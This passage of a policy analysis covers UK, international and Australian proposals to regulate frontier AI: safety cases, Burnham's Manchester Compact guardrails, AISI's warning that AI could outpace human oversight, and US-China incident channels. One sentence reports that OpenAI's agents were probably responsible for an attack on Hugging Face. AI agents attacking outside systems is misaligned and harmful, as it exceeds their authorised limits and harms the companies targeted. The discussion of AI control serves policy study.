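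Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for a simpler structure in September. It wants one independent body to write codes of practice, monitor harm and impose sanctions across the whole AI supply chain, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee also wants some uses banned outright, such as subliminal techniques. The body's remit would be much wider than frontier AI, so it would need expertise in fields as different as biometric surveillance and virology.

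### How close this comes to a mandatory safety case

The Commons committee's plan has most of the elements of a mandatory safety case. The developer would have to substantiate its claims, outsiders would check them, and an authority could stop the activity.

The bill's effect would depend heavily on whether a developer could release a model before the regulator had decided. After November 1995, an oil company could not run a platform without an accepted safety case, so it bore the cost of any delay. If the AI regulator could only prohibit deployment, a developer could release its model while officials were still reviewing the safety case. Parliament could prevent this by making the regulator's acceptance a condition of release.

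The regulator would then need enough staff to keep up with the reviews. HSE accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations in two years, or about 112 a year. If twenty developers each made six material changes a year, the AI regulator would have to review 120 assessments every year, and the workload would not fall after the first round. It could reduce the load by defining "material" narrowly, but then more changes would go unexamined.

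The bill would also have to specify what an assessment must contain. Developers could satisfy a loosely worded duty by submitting test results without arguing that the results justify release.

### The government's response

By convention, the government replies to a select committee within two months, which would be mid-January 2027. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. Byrne told him that his principles for AI echoed many of those in the committee's report. But Burnham's principles do not include a new regulator or a power to halt training, and 10 Downing Street's statement about the session, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, contains no promise of an AI safety bill.

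Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had already added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government also plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties concern the security of the services, so they would not require a developer to show that its model was safe.

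Byrne also asked whether the companies would accept independent checks. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. In Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister replies that some people in the leading laboratories are worried by the pace of development and think intervention is needed. His reply suggests that companies may support new rules in general, but it does not commit any of them to disclosing an evaluator's full findings.

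### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He proposed four guardrails as a starting point:

- People can control AI systems, notice when one is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
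- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, possibly while working inside the laboratories.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails mostly describe how developers should behave. A government that signed the Compact would presumably have to impose these duties on its own companies, but Burnham has not said whether it would need to pass a law or what would happen if it did nothing. Without entering a laboratory, the other members could check a government's laws and the qualifications of its evaluators, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators, but they would learn little about any particular model.

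The fourth guardrail may cause the most trouble with China. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors. Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights, which is hard to reconcile with that aim because criminals can download them too.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, but its members usually decide by consensus and their declarations are not legally binding. Either country could therefore weaken the Compact before signing it, or sign it and then ignore it. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

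### AISI's letter

Burnham based his warning partly on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), written by AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and dated 29 November. They wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They believed, also with high uncertainty, that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them.

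Burnham was somewhat less cautious, telling MPs that the prospect of AI improving itself without people appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributes those words to AISI, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own comment on the passage he had just read out.

The letter's assessment of existing safety methods may matter more for regulation. It says the methods have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". If that is right, no developer could now write a convincing safety case for such a system. None of Burnham's four guardrails covers that situation, so a government could accept them all and still allow a developer to train a model that nobody knew how to control.

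Burnham also pointed to a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the previous week. He said its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not established who they were. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of the increase may reflect greater willingness to report. Such attacks are evidence that people misuse AI, which is a different danger from AI escaping human control.

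### Standards before the Miami summit

Burnham's office promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 met in Miami. Britain was to take over the G20 presidency from the United States at that meeting. Burnham had earlier said that Britain would seek a single set of global principles and standards to secure transparency and access, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. He also offered other countries AISI's help in making frontier models safe.

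Such standards would have to make the guardrails measurable. To test human control, an evaluator would need to plant a realistic problem and time the whole response. Timing only how quickly a system such as OpenAI's Control Room carries out a stop order would not be enough, because most of the delay can come before anyone gives the order.

OpenAI's proposal for shared capability thresholds, published on the same day as Burnham's warning, would also need an international standard. Enforcing the thresholds everywhere would require each government to make its developers submit their models for measurement and stop at a threshold if their safeguards fell short. If the measure were perplexity, a group of national institutes could write a new text, keep it secret so that no developer trained on it, and run the test itself. Chinese and American companies would both have to trust whoever held the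 text, and a single leak would make it unusable for the test.

The American government has shown little interest in binding international rules. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, contrasts Burnham's warning with President Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Trump wrote that in September, before Burnham proposed the Compact. WSOC-TV also reports that AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. Even a willing American government would have to expand that body for it to test every frontier model against a new standard.

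The United States does cooperate on narrower matters. In the announcement reported by Diena.lt, Burnham also described a new partnership with Washington that would use AI to protect critical infrastructure. The White House accord shows that the administration will endorse outside auditors as long as companies volunteer for them. An agreement to share incident information therefore seems more achievable than one that lets foreigners stop an American training run.

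### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had already begun to discuss incidents. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

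The announcement did not require either country to limit training or admit inspectors. At most, each would tell the other about an incident that might affect it. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships, and their naval officers met every year to review complaints. That agreement did not need inspectors because each navy could see what the other's ships did.

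Governments cannot observe AI incidents so easily. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might spend a similar period wondering whether the American government had ordered the attack. A quick message through the channel could prevent retaliation if the developer had noticed the incident, told its government and been believed. The channel would help little with an incident that stayed inside one company, because the other country would have no independent way to learn of it.

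### Regulating sales from outside

Countries with few frontier developers can still decide what companies sell to their citizens. On 10 November, Australia announced that it would introduce mandatory safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies operating there. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and a new regulator would enforce the rules.

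An Australian parliamentary committee then worked out some of the details. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes the committee's plan for embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI institutes. An evaluation in London or San Francisco might count in Australia, so a developer would not have to repeat it in every country. Australia would have to trust the foreign institute, and the plan would work less well for Chinese developers because China is not in the network.

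The Australian committee also wants to stop regulators from using information that a company had to report to certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity to penalise that company. Regulators could still investigate independently. This would make honest reporting less risky, but a company might report a serious failure mainly to prevent its account from being used in a later case. The recommendations do not change Australian law by themselves.

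A country can influence AI training abroad by attaching conditions to sales. Medicines regulators already inspect foreign factories and can keep out products from any that refuse. An AI regulator could likewise require evidence of how a developer had trained and contained its model before allowing the model to be sold. The developer could refuse and give up that market. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal Llama models from the European Union, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

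The size of the market affects that choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns £50 billion a year, 4 per cent of it in Britain, and that Britain will exclude the company for three months unless it pauses training. The exclusion would cost

£50 billion × 0.04 × 0.25 = £0.5 billion

If the pause would cost the company £2.5 billion in delayed products, it would rather lose its British sales. But if countries that account for 25 per cent of its revenue set the same condition, exclusion from their markets would cost about £3.1 billion, so the company would do better to pause. Common standards would therefore give Britain and Australia more influence together than either has alone, especially if the European Union applied them too.

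Excluding a model also has drawbacks for the country that does it. British companies would lose a useful tool while their foreign competitors kept it, and criminals abroad could still use the model to attack British hospitals. The developer could also keep running more capable models internally, which doesn't require British customers. Market rules are least effective against a foreign company that publishes its weights and earns nothing in Britain, because it has no sales there to lose and people in Britain can download the model anyway.
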